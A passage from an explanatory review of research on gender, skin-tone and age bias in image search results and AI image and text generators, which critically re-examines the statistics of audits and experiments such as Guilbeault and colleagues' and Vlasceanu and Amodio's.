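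In search results for "person", 35 per cent of the photographs of women and 2 per cent of those of men had sexual tags. These figures may not accurately measure how sexualised the photographs were, because the list of sexual words included "love" and the software may have learned to attach such words to women whatever they were doing. Otterbacher and colleagues concede that their tools may add bias. Human coders could have checked whether the photographs themselves were sexualised or only the tags.

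### Four search engines and the size of the face

Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, extended the test to Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. In March 2021 they ran 240 automated browsers from Ohio, northern California and London, all searching in English, and analysed the pictures that showed a single face.

They report the balance of women and men as an odds ratio, and interpret Bing's value of 0.23 for "person" as meaning that Bing was four times as likely to show men as women. That overstates the difference. The figure divides the odds that a picture shows a woman by the odds that it shows a man. When almost every picture shows one or the other, the second odds are simply the first turned upside down, so the odds ratio is the square of the number of women per man:

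women per man = √0.228 ≈ 0.48

share of women = 0.48 / (1 + 0.48) ≈ 32%

That is about two men for every woman, much the same as Otterbacher and colleagues had found on Bing a few years earlier. The same conversion gives 30 per cent women for "intelligent person" on Google, which matches the percentage in the paper's own graph. For all four engines, it gives:

| Search engine | Women among results for "person" | Women among results for "intelligent person" |
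|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Google's 53 per cent and Baidu's 46 per cent are not statistically different from an even split. Adding "intelligent" reduced the share of women on three engines and raised it on Yandex, where it had been very low. As with the "black grandma" searches, the web alone can hardly explain such wide differences between engines. Some of the differences may come from what each engine had indexed, since Baidu and Yandex mainly serve users in other languages.

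Ulloa and colleagues also measured the height of the head as a fraction of the height of the visible body. Earlier researchers had named the tendency to show men's faces and women's bodies "face-ism" and found that people rate somebody as more intelligent and assertive when the face fills more of the picture. On Google, the average fraction was 0.06 lower for women than for men in results for "person", and 0.20 lower, a large difference, for "intelligent person". The difference disappeared when the queries were "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man". On Yandex, men's bodies took up more of the picture than women's, both for "person" and for both pairs of gendered queries.

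Ulloa and colleagues report that 13 of 24 comparisons of numbers and faces went against women, seven showed no significant difference and four went in their favor. Their tables seem to give 12, eight and four. On either count, about half went against women, and they advise judging engines and queries case by case.

Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, studied how sexism affects what users notice. Ulloa and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results. The searches for teenagers and hairstyles became public because they startled someone. Searchers who already expect a skew are unlikely to report it, so a company that waits for complaints may not learn of it.

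### What people really type

Researchers chose nearly all of these queries themselves, often because they expected a skew. Gleason and colleagues instead collected real image queries from 643 Americans who had installed a browser extension in late 2020, and reran all 54,070 distinct queries on Google and Bing in August 2022.

The researchers kept only queries that returned images of people without specifying who those people should be, so they excluded "Taylor Swift" and "fall outfits women". That left 1,481 queries, or about 3 per cent. Fashion made up more than 30 per cent of them, followed by art, children and sport. None of the 15 most common categories is specifically about work, although a search for "nurse" might fall under medicine. The occupational studies therefore describe a small part of what people look for, though on Google that can still be a great many searches.

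For these everyday queries, Gleason and colleagues found no statistically significant gender gap on either engine. Sport leaned towards men and fashion towards women, but after they corrected for the number of comparisons, no category differed clearly from the population. They had removed 659 queries that returned sexual images, to protect the crowd workers who labelled the pictures, so they could not have found a result like Noble's for "black girls".

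Skin tone was far more one-sided. Gleason and colleagues used the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and the most common value on both engines was 2. Between 63 and 69 per cent of Google's pictures scored 3 or lower. They had no population figure, so they compared the averages with the middle of the scale, 5.5. This is a poor benchmark because most Americans are white, and a representative sample of them would probably fall below it too. The skin tones in the results are plainly light, but these figures don't show how much lighter they are than those of the US population.

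The benchmark for age is much better. Half of Americans are older than 38.9, yet between 81 and 87 per cent of the pictures showed somebody who looked 40 or younger. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025, *Nature*) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that the women in them look younger than the men, especially in high-status occupations. Older women may therefore be harder to find than the figures for age or gender alone suggest.

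The discarded queries also show that Black participants were much more likely to type "Black" when searching for people. According to the regression, the word appeared in about 10 per cent of Black women's people queries and about 1 per cent of other women's. The estimate is rough because the sample included only 49 Black people, but it suggests that some searchers add a word to find people who look like them, while others get such results without doing so.

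### Small changes to the query

In a later audit, researchers at the University of Washington found that Google's results for "CEO" now matched the current statistics for women and men, but that fewer women appeared when they searched for "CEO United States". The drop resembles the change Ulloa and colleagues found between "person" and "intelligent person", which led them to conclude that any debiasing by Google had been superficial.

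They may be right, but neither audit shows that Google had adjusted the shorter queries. Adding "United States" could also have changed the meaning of the query, favouring lists of the people who run the largest American companies, nearly all of whom are men. A fair test would use many pairs of queries, some famous and some that no journalist or researcher had complained about. If only the famous queries were balanced, selective correction would be the most likely explanation.

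Language matters in a similar way. Lam and colleagues searched for job titles translated for 18 countries and found that the same jobs tended to be shown as mostly male or mostly female everywhere. Women appeared in 84 per cent of the Japanese results for nurses and 80 per cent of the British ones. For professors, they appeared in 22 per cent of the German results and 19 per cent of the Hindi ones. In languages with gendered job titles, Pew used the masculine form wherever people also use it generically, such as *cocinero* for a Spanish cook. Many people would search this way, but the masculine word may itself bring up more men, as with *infirmier*. Pew also did not have comparable workforce figures for all these countries, so it could not say whether any of the results were skewed.

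### Guessing gender and race from a photograph

In all these counts, a person or a program guesses a stranger's gender or race from a picture. The benchmarks usually rely on what people report about themselves or members of their household. A light-skinned Black woman, or a Hispanic man whom strangers take for white, might be classified differently in the image results than in the labour statistics. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from differences in labelling.

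Agreement between labellers gives some idea of how large the problem is. Gleason and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81–0.85 for gender and 0.79–0.83 for age, but only 0.44–0.52 for skin tone. The labellers, most of whom were light-skinned, also chose tones that were weakly correlated with their own. Lighting and make-up presumably made the task harder. Claims about a difference of a few points in skin tone or race deserve less confidence than similar claims about gender.

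Skin tone also differs from race. Researchers could classify photographs of a dark-skinned Indian doctor and a light-skinned Black doctor differently depending on whether they record skin tone or race. *An Image of Society* reports people of colour and *Perceptions in Pixels* reports skin tone, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Software labels gender faster than people do, but it makes errors. In Ulloa and colleagues' study of four engines, Amazon's image recognition service tagged 1,608 faces as female. A research assistant judged 125 of these tags (8 per cent) to be wrong, and the team corrected them by hand. The tool Otterbacher and colleagues used in 2017 was less accurate. In a test set, it correctly identified 60 per cent of the photographs of women and 67 per cent of those of men. That difference would exaggerate a shortage of women but is too small to create one. When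 people instead of software labelled the photographs returned for the search "person", they still found 55 per cent men and 27 per cent women.

Most of these studies sorted everyone into women and men. Gleason and colleagues let labellers choose "non-binary presenting", but that label also describes how someone looks to a stranger. Such counts can measure how often search engines return people who look like women, but not how often they return transgender or non-binary people.

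### The audits of 2025

Recent audits have moved away from jobs. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) covers searches before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women made up 42.5 per cent of the candidates on the official lists, but on average 38.7 per cent of the people in Google's image results in one round of searches and 39.1 per cent in another. This gap of about 3.5 points is small compared with those for chief executives or authors. Candidate lists are an unusually good benchmark because they cover exactly the people a voter is looking for.

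The wording of the query had a bigger effect. When the researchers searched specifically for women candidates, the results showed as many men as women. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) had already reported in *Finding the white male*, based on two audits, that political image searches under-represent and misrepresent both women and non-white politicians.

*Invisible in Search?* (2025) applies the method to a historical event, which image results cannot change. The researchers searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 simulated locations, in each country's official language and sometimes a second one, and collected 4,381 results. They asked, among other things, whether a country's present-day gender equality score influences how many of the victims in its results are women. Because the victims are the same wherever the search comes from, this design can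 separate the effect of place and language from the historical facts. However, the surviving photographs are an imperfect benchmark, because perpetrators and liberating armies took many of them.

Researchers studying occupations now seem more interested in image generators than in image search engines. Google has begun to use image generators in search. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) asked two generators, Ideogram and DALL·E 3, for pictures of people at work, and grouped the jobs by women's share of each job's workforce in Finland.

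| Jobs in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Less than 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

The share of women in Ideogram's pictures fell within the real range for every group of jobs, while DALL·E 3 showed almost no women except in the most female jobs. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) had also found differences between two older generators, with DALL·E 2 drawing too many women as telemarketers and Stable Diffusion too few, compared with American labour statistics. Companies train such programs largely on pictures from the web, so gaps this wide suggest that the companies' choices of material and settings matter a great deal.

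## Whether pictures change beliefs more than text does

A writer can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, but a photograph of a doctor usually shows it. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) start from this difference in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They argue that online pictures tie jobs and social roles to one gender more strongly than online text does, and that searching for pictures has more effect on what people think than searching for text does. Kay and colleagues could not test this in 2015 because they compared pages of pictures only with one another. The comparison with text matters to the claim that search engines shape society, because image results would do little additional harm if people picked up the same ideas from reading.

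### Counting faces in 3,495 categories

The researchers used all 3,495 categories of people in WordNet, a database of English words. Some are occupations, such as carpenter, and others are general roles, such as neighbour. In August 2020 they downloaded Google's top 100 images for each category, 349,500 in total, from new accounts with no search history. Software cropped the faces, and three workers on Mechanical Turk labelled the gender of each one. The researchers then gave every category a score from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), which converts to a percentage like this:

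share of men = (1 + score) / 2

The average score was 0.14, or 57 per cent men. In news text, the average for the same categories was 0.03. For 685 occupations, the researchers could also use American labour statistics:

| Source | Average score for 685 occupations | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, 2020 | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| Labour statistics, 2019 | 0.08 | 54% |
| News text | 0.00 | no equivalent |

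Men's share of the faces was therefore 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of the workforce. Pew found a six-point gap in 2018, though the two teams chose different jobs and counted differently. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so many individual jobs must have been further off.

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected to belong to each category, on a slider with the same scale. On average, the image results were 0.025 more male than these answers, and the news text was 0.084 less male. The paper's abstract calls the under-representation of women "substantially worse" in images than in public opinion, but 0.025 is a very small difference. Image results matched what Americans expect better than the news did, which gives some support to the view that search results reflect public opinion.

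In *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review for the Wikipedia editors' newspaper The Signpost, Bri and Bayer (2024) wondered how much of the reported bias was "Google selection bias". The study they reviewed can't answer that, because the researchers saw only the pictures Google returned. The researchers found a similar skew on Wikipedia, where Google had not chosen the pictures and 68 per cent of the faces were male. But one reader of the review pointed out a separate reason for Wikipedia's skew, which is that many of its pictures have to be at least 95 years old to be free of copyright, and more old pictures show men.

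Other counts also found more men, including the audits of political searches by Rohrbach and colleagues, the second of which covered 152,098 images. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, collected 11.3 million Google images for about 40,000 common English words and found that 67 per cent of the faces were male. Most of those words don't name people, so this figure describes who appears when a picture happens to include a person. An AI model labelled the faces, which may have raised the figure, because software in the 2024 study found a larger shortage of women than human coders did. Gleason and colleagues, however, found no clear gender gap in everyday queries that Americans had typed. The size of the skew evidently depends a good deal on which words researchers search for.

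### Reading gender from text

News articles contain no faces to count, so Guilbeault and colleagues used word embeddings. A program reads a large amount of text and gives each word a vector, so that words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. The main model they used had learned from more than 100 billion words of Google News. They compared each category with five male words (man, his, he, male, boy) and five female words (woman, her, she, female, girl), using cosine similarity, as joint image-text models do:

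raw score = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words

If "carpenter" had an average similarity of 0.25 to the male words and 0.15 to the female ones, for example, its raw score would be the difference, 0.10. The actual raw scores ranged from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". Because the picture scores ranged from −1 to 1, the researchers rescaled the text scores to the same range. In effect, they divided the positive scores by 0.33 and the negative ones by 0.42. "Carpenter" would then have a final score of 0.30.

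The stretched text scale has the same end points as the picture scale but measures something different. A picture score of 0.30 means that 65 per cent of the faces are men's. A text score of 0.30 means that the word's male association is 30 per cent as strong as that of "guy". If "guy" had scored 0.66, every other male category would have received half its score, even though journalists had used those other words in the same way. The paper's statement that the male bias is "more than four times stronger" in images than in text therefore has no clear meaning.

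Guilbeault and colleagues report that their result holds with other ways of adjusting the scores, other gendered words and several other language models, so it is unlikely to come from one odd formula. However, any such comparison has to decide how much word similarity equals one percentage point of faces, and there is no correct conversion. In their 2026 paper, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan avoid part of the problem by comparing text scores only within the same model, or standardising them before combining models, because the models differ in scale. They also note that the gendered words determine where zero falls. An average of zero for occupations in news text therefore does not mean that journalists wrote about equal numbers of women and men.

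Word frequency can also distort the score. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that two widely used embedding methods tend to make common words look male. This happened even after they shuffled the text at random, which destroys any real association between a word and a gender. A text score can therefore show bias that isn't in the text itself. Guilbeault and colleagues say their findings hold when they control for word frequency, so frequency is probably not the main explanation for them.

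Bri and Bayer checked the documentation of the "Wikipedia" text model and found that its training text also included Gigaword, a collection of newswire stories. Gigaword has 4.3 billion words or word-like units, and the paper gives the size of all the training text as 5.6 billion, so most of it was not from Wikipedia. Any conclusion that Wikipedia's articles are more balanced than its pictures is therefore doubtful.

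The basic argument does not depend on embeddings, since a text can leave gender out and a photograph of a face rarely does. Scores for pictures and text also correlate at 0.5 across the categories, so broadly the same categories score as more male in both. However, embeddings can't establish how much stronger the pictures are.

### Searching for pictures or for words

The experiment avoided these problems by having people code the text by hand. In March 2022 the researchers recruited a sample of Americans representative by sex, age and ethnicity, and 423 of them completed one of the three main versions of the task. Each participant was given 22 occupations, chosen at random from a list of 54 that included immunologist and dressmaker. One group searched Google Images for a picture of each occupation and uploaded it. A second group did the same with written descriptions from Google News. A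 control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants moved a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they most associated with the occupation.

The uploaded pictures were far more gendered than the uploaded texts. Coders marked each upload as female (−1), neutral (0) or male (1), and the researchers averaged these scores for each occupation. For example, if eight of ten pictures of geneticists showed men and two showed women, the average would be 0.6. If seven of ten texts about geneticists were neutral, two used "he" and one used "she", the average would be 0.1. Ignoring whether the association was male or female, the actual difference between pictures and text was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

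The associations participants then reported differed much less. They were 0.06 stronger after searching for pictures than after searching for text, and stronger than in the control group by the same amount (*p* < 0.001 for both). This is 3 per cent of the length of the two-unit slider. The paper's example is the job of model, which participants rated −0.32 after searching for text and −0.62 after searching for pictures. That difference is five times the average, so the example makes the typical effect look larger than it is.

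The text group's average was only 0.001 away from the control group's. The researchers' equivalence test rules out only differences of 0.11 or more, so text could still have had a small effect. But participants were randomly assigned to groups, and the direct comparison between pictures and text is good evidence that image searches influenced the ratings more.

Much of the difference between pictures and text may have arisen because the texts contained so little about gender. To test whether pictures still have a stronger effect when both indicate gender, Guilbeault and colleagues compared participants who uploaded gendered pictures with those who uploaded gendered texts about the same occupations. The average strength of association was 0.41 for pictures and 0.35 for text. This evidence is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to upload gendered texts. People who chose an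 article about a male engineer may have differed from those who chose a neutral one. Readers are also more likely to miss a single "he" in an article than a face in a picture.

Participants in the experiment saw unaltered results from Google Images, whereas Kay and colleagues had varied the gender balance of the results. Pictures that matched the labour statistics might have produced the same 0.06, since each one would still have shown a man or a woman. The study therefore supports the claim that looking at pictures strengthens gender associations, but it does not show how much of this was due to skewed results.

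After the searches, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one part, they press the same key for male words and science words, and another key for female words and liberal arts words. In another part, the pairings change. Someone who is faster with the first arrangement gets a positive score, which psychologists interpret as an unconscious association between men and science. The scores are differences in reaction time divided by a standard deviation:

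| Comparison | Difference in score | *p* value |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and control | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| Text and control | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Pictures and text | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Only the last line bears on whether pictures change beliefs more than text does, and its result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Participants took the test again three days later, and only those who had searched for pictures still differed significantly from the control group. Bri and Bayer describe this as a lasting difference between pictures and text, but the paper reports it as a difference from the control group. A significant result for pictures and a non-significant one for text do not show that the two differ significantly from each other.

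Bri and Bayer also point to long-standing doubts about whether the test is reliable and measures what it should. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that debate and call their implicit results "suggestive". Across their own studies, the scores were less stable than the slider ratings. The evidence for a lasting effect is rather limited, because the three-day result comes from this weaker measure.

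The researchers had run a nearly identical experiment before, without a control group, and report that the new one replicated it. In *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (2025), Reese describes Guilbeault's concern about what people absorb when they spend all day online. The experiment's task took about 35 minutes, which is too short to test the effect of that much exposure. The control group had also spent years looking at the internet, so the experiment measured only what one more session added.

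Later summaries have been less accurate. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes the biases in pictures as more "psychologically impactful than those captured by corresponding text models". But the text group read news articles, and the researchers did not test the psychological impact of the text models.

### Whether an association is a belief

The title of the 2024 paper refers to bias, and its abstract says that searching for pictures amplifies bias in "participants' beliefs". Participants, however, rated which gender they associated with a job. If 88 per cent of nurses are women, a well-informed person who treats the slider as a percentage would choose −0.76, but one who is confident that the next nurse will be a woman might choose −1. A participant who has just uploaded a picture of a female model may move the slider further towards "female"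 because a woman is on their mind, without changing their estimate of how many models are women. The researchers write of pictures "priming" the ratings.

The scoring of the ratings adds to the difficulty because it measured the strength of each association and ignored its direction. If a participant found a picture of a woman programming and their rating moved from 0 to −0.2, toward women, that would count as more bias, even though most programmers are men.

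A stronger association can also be more accurate. The British survey by Garnham and colleagues suggests that people would guess, on average, that a job with 10 per cent women has about 29 per cent. On the slider, that guess would be 0.42 and the true figure 0.80. If pictures moved someone's answer from 0.42 to 0.48, the change would count as an increase in bias in the experiment, even though the new answer was closer to the truth.

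Associations are still worth taking seriously, because people may act on the first picture that comes to mind, whatever percentage they would give if asked. An employer who knows that a third of a firm's engineers are women might still direct a question to the man in the room. But Kay and colleagues came closer to measuring a belief about the world by asking for percentages, which can be checked against labour statistics.

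### Age as a test of accuracy

The same problem affects an old argument among psychologists over whether common stereotypes survive because they are roughly true, or whether they exaggerate or invent differences. Gender in occupations is an awkward test case because most nurses are women, so the argument soon becomes one about degree. Traits such as warmth have no agreed true value.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) examines age instead. Official statistics record age, and in the American workforce as a whole women are about as old as men. Women's share of an occupation did not correlate significantly with its workers' median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. If pictures consistently show working women as younger than working men, they are not exaggerating a real age difference in the workforce as a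 whole.

The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the Google images from the 2024 study, coders had placed each face in one of seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over. Women were on average 0.37 of an age group younger than men. The groups have different widths, so there is no exact conversion to years, but for most adults the gap would be about three to six years. It persisted in searches that specified a gender, such as "female doctor" and "male doctor".

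Coders can misjudge people's ages from photographs, especially when there is make-up or a filter. The researchers therefore also used celebrity pictures for which they knew the person's date of birth and when the photograph was taken. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia, so flattering photographs can't fully explain the age gap. But celebrities are a poor guide to the workforce, because film companies may prefer younger actresses, in which case the pictures would accurately reflect a biased industry. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that hiring in entertainment probably contributes to the gap.

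Delecourt also told Walsh, who described the study for the University of California, that the team had looked at text because of the point about make-up, and had found the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, the main text model, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. A correlation that high may mean that the two scales partly measure the same thing, though the pattern also appeared in eight other models.

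The comparison with official statistics is less detailed than the headline claim suggests, because the statistics don't give women's and men's ages separately for each occupation. The researchers used five broad industries instead. Google's pictures showed men as older in all five, but in sales, services and production, the statistics showed women as older in every year examined. This is strong evidence that the overall pattern in the pictures is inaccurate.

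It does not show that the pictures are wrong about any particular job. Women may have entered some prestigious professions in large numbers only recently, so the women in them could really be younger than the men. This matters because Guilbeault and colleagues emphasise that the age gap in pictures is widest in high-status, well-paid occupations. That trend is also very weak. The gap's correlations with status, prestige and earnings range from 0.08 to 0.11, so each accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

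### Estimates of age and choices about hiring

In November 2023 the researchers repeated the search task with 459 Americans and the same 54 occupations. One group uploaded a picture of each occupation, labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in the job. The control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things and also estimated the average age for each job. They also said which gender was most likely to do each job and what age would be ideal for a new hire.

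| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| Uploaded a woman, compared with uploaded a man | 5.46 years lower |
| Uploaded a woman, compared with control group | 1.75 years lower |
| Uploaded a man, compared with control group | 0.64 years higher |
| Control group: job seen as female, compared with job seen as male | 2.15 years lower |
| Extra age gap in the picture group | 0.84 years |

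Participants chose their own pictures, so the study does not show that image searches widen the perceived age gap by 5.46 years. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women could have picked a picture of a young woman and then given a low age, without the picture having changed their belief. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, one expert nevertheless wrote that the study "causally demonstrates" that image searches widen the gap by this amount.

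The 5.46-year gap is also hard to reconcile with the next two figures. If uploading a woman lowers the estimate by 1.75 years and uploading a man raises it by 0.64, the gap should be about 2.4 years. The paper says the 5.46 figure holds occupation constant, but some of it probably still comes from differences between jobs, since people are likely to upload women for jobs such as fashion model and men for jobs such as chief executive.

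The last line of the table is a better estimate of the effect of the search itself. People in the control group already gave lower ages for jobs they saw as female. The gap between women and men was 0.84 years wider in the picture group, after allowing for the occupation and for each participant's tendency to guess high or low. With a standard error of 0.31, the true figure is probably between about 0.2 and 1.5 years. This comparison is imperfect because it uses the gender of the uploaded picture in one group and the participant's opinion about the job in the other, and a participant could upload a picture of a woman for a job they considered male. Assigning people at random to see a woman or a man doing the same job would have been a better test.

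The evidence on hiring is weaker still. According to the abstract, searching for images amplifies bias in "hiring preferences". The main result behind this is that, across the 54 occupations, the control group's ideal new hire was older for jobs they considered more male (*r* = 0.58). The ideal age was also higher for jobs where the other group had uploaded more men (*r* = 0.45). But all the ideal ages came from the control group, who had been searching for things like apples, so they can't show that looking at pictures of workers changed anyone's preferences. They also don't directly show a preference for younger women and older men, since participants gave one ideal age for each job, not separate ages for female and male applicants.

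People in the picture group rated how willing they would be to hire the person they had uploaded, and the researchers say these ratings support their conclusion. But the control group gave no similar ratings, so we can't tell whether the search affected willingness to hire. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan nevertheless repeat the claim in their 2026 paper that exposure to biased online content shifts hiring preferences. Experiments with unfamiliar trades have tested hiring choices more directly.

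Outside researchers mostly welcomed the 2025 study. Danaë Metaxa, who led *An Image of Society*, told Science News that discrimination against older women was well known but had been hard to prove with numbers. Metaxa considered it harmful for women to see themselves portrayed as if their lives declined in their 30s or 40s. The Science News article, *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, also mentions a commentary by the sociologist Ana Macanovic, who warned that such biases could intensify as more people use AI.

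The Spanish reactions included more criticism. Marian Blanco Ruiz, a lecturer in audiovisual communication, told Science Media Centre Spain that the measuring tools were themselves biased, and wanted a qualitative study that also considered race and class. The expert who had read the 5.46 years as an effect noted that the participants and official statistics were all American, and that nobody had identified how the bias passes from one medium to another. As with the 2024 experiment, the researchers had already run a similar version and report that the results agreed.

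### Résumés written by ChatGPT

In another test in the 2025 paper, the researchers, rather than the participants, decided which gender appeared. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for the same 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity and perceived age. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of experience than those with male names. Since only the names differed, they must have caused the difference.

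ChatGPT then scored these résumés and several thousand others from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and older men scored highest, but the effects were tiny. After allowing for occupation and name, each year of age added about 0.04 points, so twenty years would add less than one point. Young women scored higher than young men, so Science News oversimplifies when it reports that the program rated female applicants as less qualified.

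Its headline also overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not test whether online pictures had caused ChatGPT's bias. Guilbeault told Reese that the source was probably human-made material, but that it is nearly impossible to trace because AI companies are secretive about training.

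## A loop from society to search results and back

If ChatGPT learned from human-made material to give women younger ages and shorter careers, employers who read its résumés could pass that bias on, and photographs of the people they hire would carry it back to the web. People who say that search engines both reflect and shape society usually have a loop like this in mind. For image results, it has four links:

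1. Inequality in a society affects which pictures a search returns.
2. The pictures affect what people believe.
3. What people believe affects their choices, such as whom they hire.
4. Their choices affect how unequal the society is, and which pictures people publish next.

The evidence for these links is uneven. Comparisons between countries suggest that inequality affects image results, and experiments show that pictures affect what people say about a job, at least for a few minutes. Evidence on whether pictures also affect people's choices comes mostly from hypothetical hiring decisions. Nobody has traced the effect of image results on real careers. Image generators, which learn from web pictures and add new ones, now provide some evidence on where future pictures come from.

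### Searching for "person" in 58 countries

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), the psychologists Vlasceanu and Amodio tested every step in this chain up to the hiring decision. To compare countries, they needed a query that means much the same everywhere. Many languages have gendered job titles, but a word such as the Spanish *persona* covers both women and men.

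In August 2021 a research assistant searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language, using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. The researchers had planned to cover 153 countries, but the VPN worked in only 37. The assistant then counted the women and men in the first 100 results, without knowing what the researchers expected to find.

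Vlasceanu and Amodio compared these counts with the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on women's position in the economy, education, health and politics. Iceland scored highest, at 0.82, so its inequality score was 0.18. The more unequal a country was, the more men appeared in its results (β = 0.47, *p* = 0.003). In November a different assistant repeated the searches, this time in 52 countries, and the result was similar (β = 0.50, *p* < 0.001).

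With a single predictor, this β equals the correlation, so its square shows that gender inequality accounted for 22 per cent of the variation between countries in the first round and 25 per cent in the second. About 90 per cent of the people in the results from Hungary and Turkey were men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and 30 per cent in Belgium.

These results did not reflect the population, since far fewer than 90 per cent of Hungarians are men. If they reflected something about Hungary, it was probably who gets photographed and published there, which may depend on who holds prominent positions. As with most earlier counts, it is unclear whether the high share of men came from the images available on the web or from how Google ranked them.

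A correlation between countries could also have other explanations. More equal countries tend to be richer, and may have more professional photographers and a larger supply of stock pictures. Adjusting for women's share of the population made little difference, and the paper reports further checks in an appendix. But in a sample of 52 countries, it is hard to separate influences that tend to occur together, especially when some countries share a language. Searches in two Spanish-speaking countries draw on many of the same web pages, so two such observations provide less than twice the information of one.

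Translation is another weak point. The researchers used Google Translate and checked each word by translating it back, but even a correct translation can be used differently from the original word. If people in one country say the word for "person" every day, but in another it appears mainly on official forms, the pictures that accompany it will differ for reasons unrelated to equality. Vlasceanu and Amodio found no significant difference between languages with and without gendered nouns, though the difference in the first round was fairly close to significant (*p* = 0.09).

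The counts also changed considerably between rounds. For the 30 countries that the paper compares across both rounds, the correlation between August and November was 0.60. Inequality can hardly have changed much in three months, so most of the change in the counts must have come from changes at Google, new pictures or differences between the two assistants. Random noise of this kind usually hides a correlation instead of creating one, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.5. The two rounds are reasonable evidence that image results vary with gender inequality, but poor evidence that inequality causes the difference.

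### Hiring a peruker

To find out whether such results affect people, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pictures for four trades that few of them would know: peruker (wig maker), lapidary (gem cutter), draper (cloth seller) and chandler (candle maker or ship supplier). The researchers used real Google results but changed the mix, so that for each trade a participant saw a page with either 90 per cent men, like the results for "person" in Hungary, or 50 per cent, like those in Iceland.

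Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job before and after seeing the page. They then said who was most likely to be hired and finally chose between photographs of a male and a female applicant.

The paper gives percentages for who seemed typical of the job, but only test statistics for the two hiring questions. A little algebra recovers the missing figures. If a share *p* of *n* answers favours the woman, the statistic that compares the answers with an even split is:

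χ² = *n* × (2*p* − 1)²

Each of the 130 participants judged four trades, which gives about 260 answers for each kind of page. The results are:

| Question after seeing the pictures | Chose a woman after a page with 10% women | Chose a woman after a page with 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? | 31% | 58% |
| Who is most likely to be hired? | 27% | 56% |
| Which applicant would you hire? | 39% | 64% |

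These are large effects for one page of pictures, but most of the difference in the top row came from the balanced page. By the same algebra, participants had chosen a woman between 36 and 39 per cent of the time before seeing any pictures. The page of men lowered that by a few points, which was not statistically significant, while the balanced page raised it by about 19 points. Participants already tended to assume that a peruker was a man, so the page of men gave them little new information.

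Vlasceanu and Amodio describe people's answers after seeing the balanced page as more egalitarian. That fits the top two rows, but not the choice of applicant. People's choices were further from an even split after the balanced page (14 points, in favour of the woman) than after the page of men (11 points, in favour of the man).

Two follow-up experiments compared pages showing 90 per cent men with pages showing 70 per cent women, the balance found in Belgium. In one, with 137 participants, the mostly male page did shift people's idea of the job significantly towards men, by about 11 points, and the mostly female page shifted it towards women by about 32 points. In the other, with 128 participants, people chose the female applicant about 33 points more often after seeing mostly women. The effect therefore works in both directions and does not depend on people being especially ready to believe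 that perukers are men.

The researchers also estimated that, in the first experiment, 66 per cent of the effect on hiring came through beliefs about who is typical of the job (confidence interval 47 to 92). This supports the link between beliefs and choices, but less firmly than the percentage suggests, because they randomly assigned the pictures and not the beliefs. Participants also chose an applicant just after saying who was typical of the job, so some may have chosen one to match that answer.

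### Why unfamiliar jobs give larger effects

In the peruker experiments, raising the share of women in the search results from 10 to 50 per cent made people 27 percentage points more likely to name a woman as typical. With the 7 per cent coefficient from the 2015 study of occupations, the same change would raise an estimate of women's share of a job by only 2.8 points. Two features of the peruker experiments help explain the difference.

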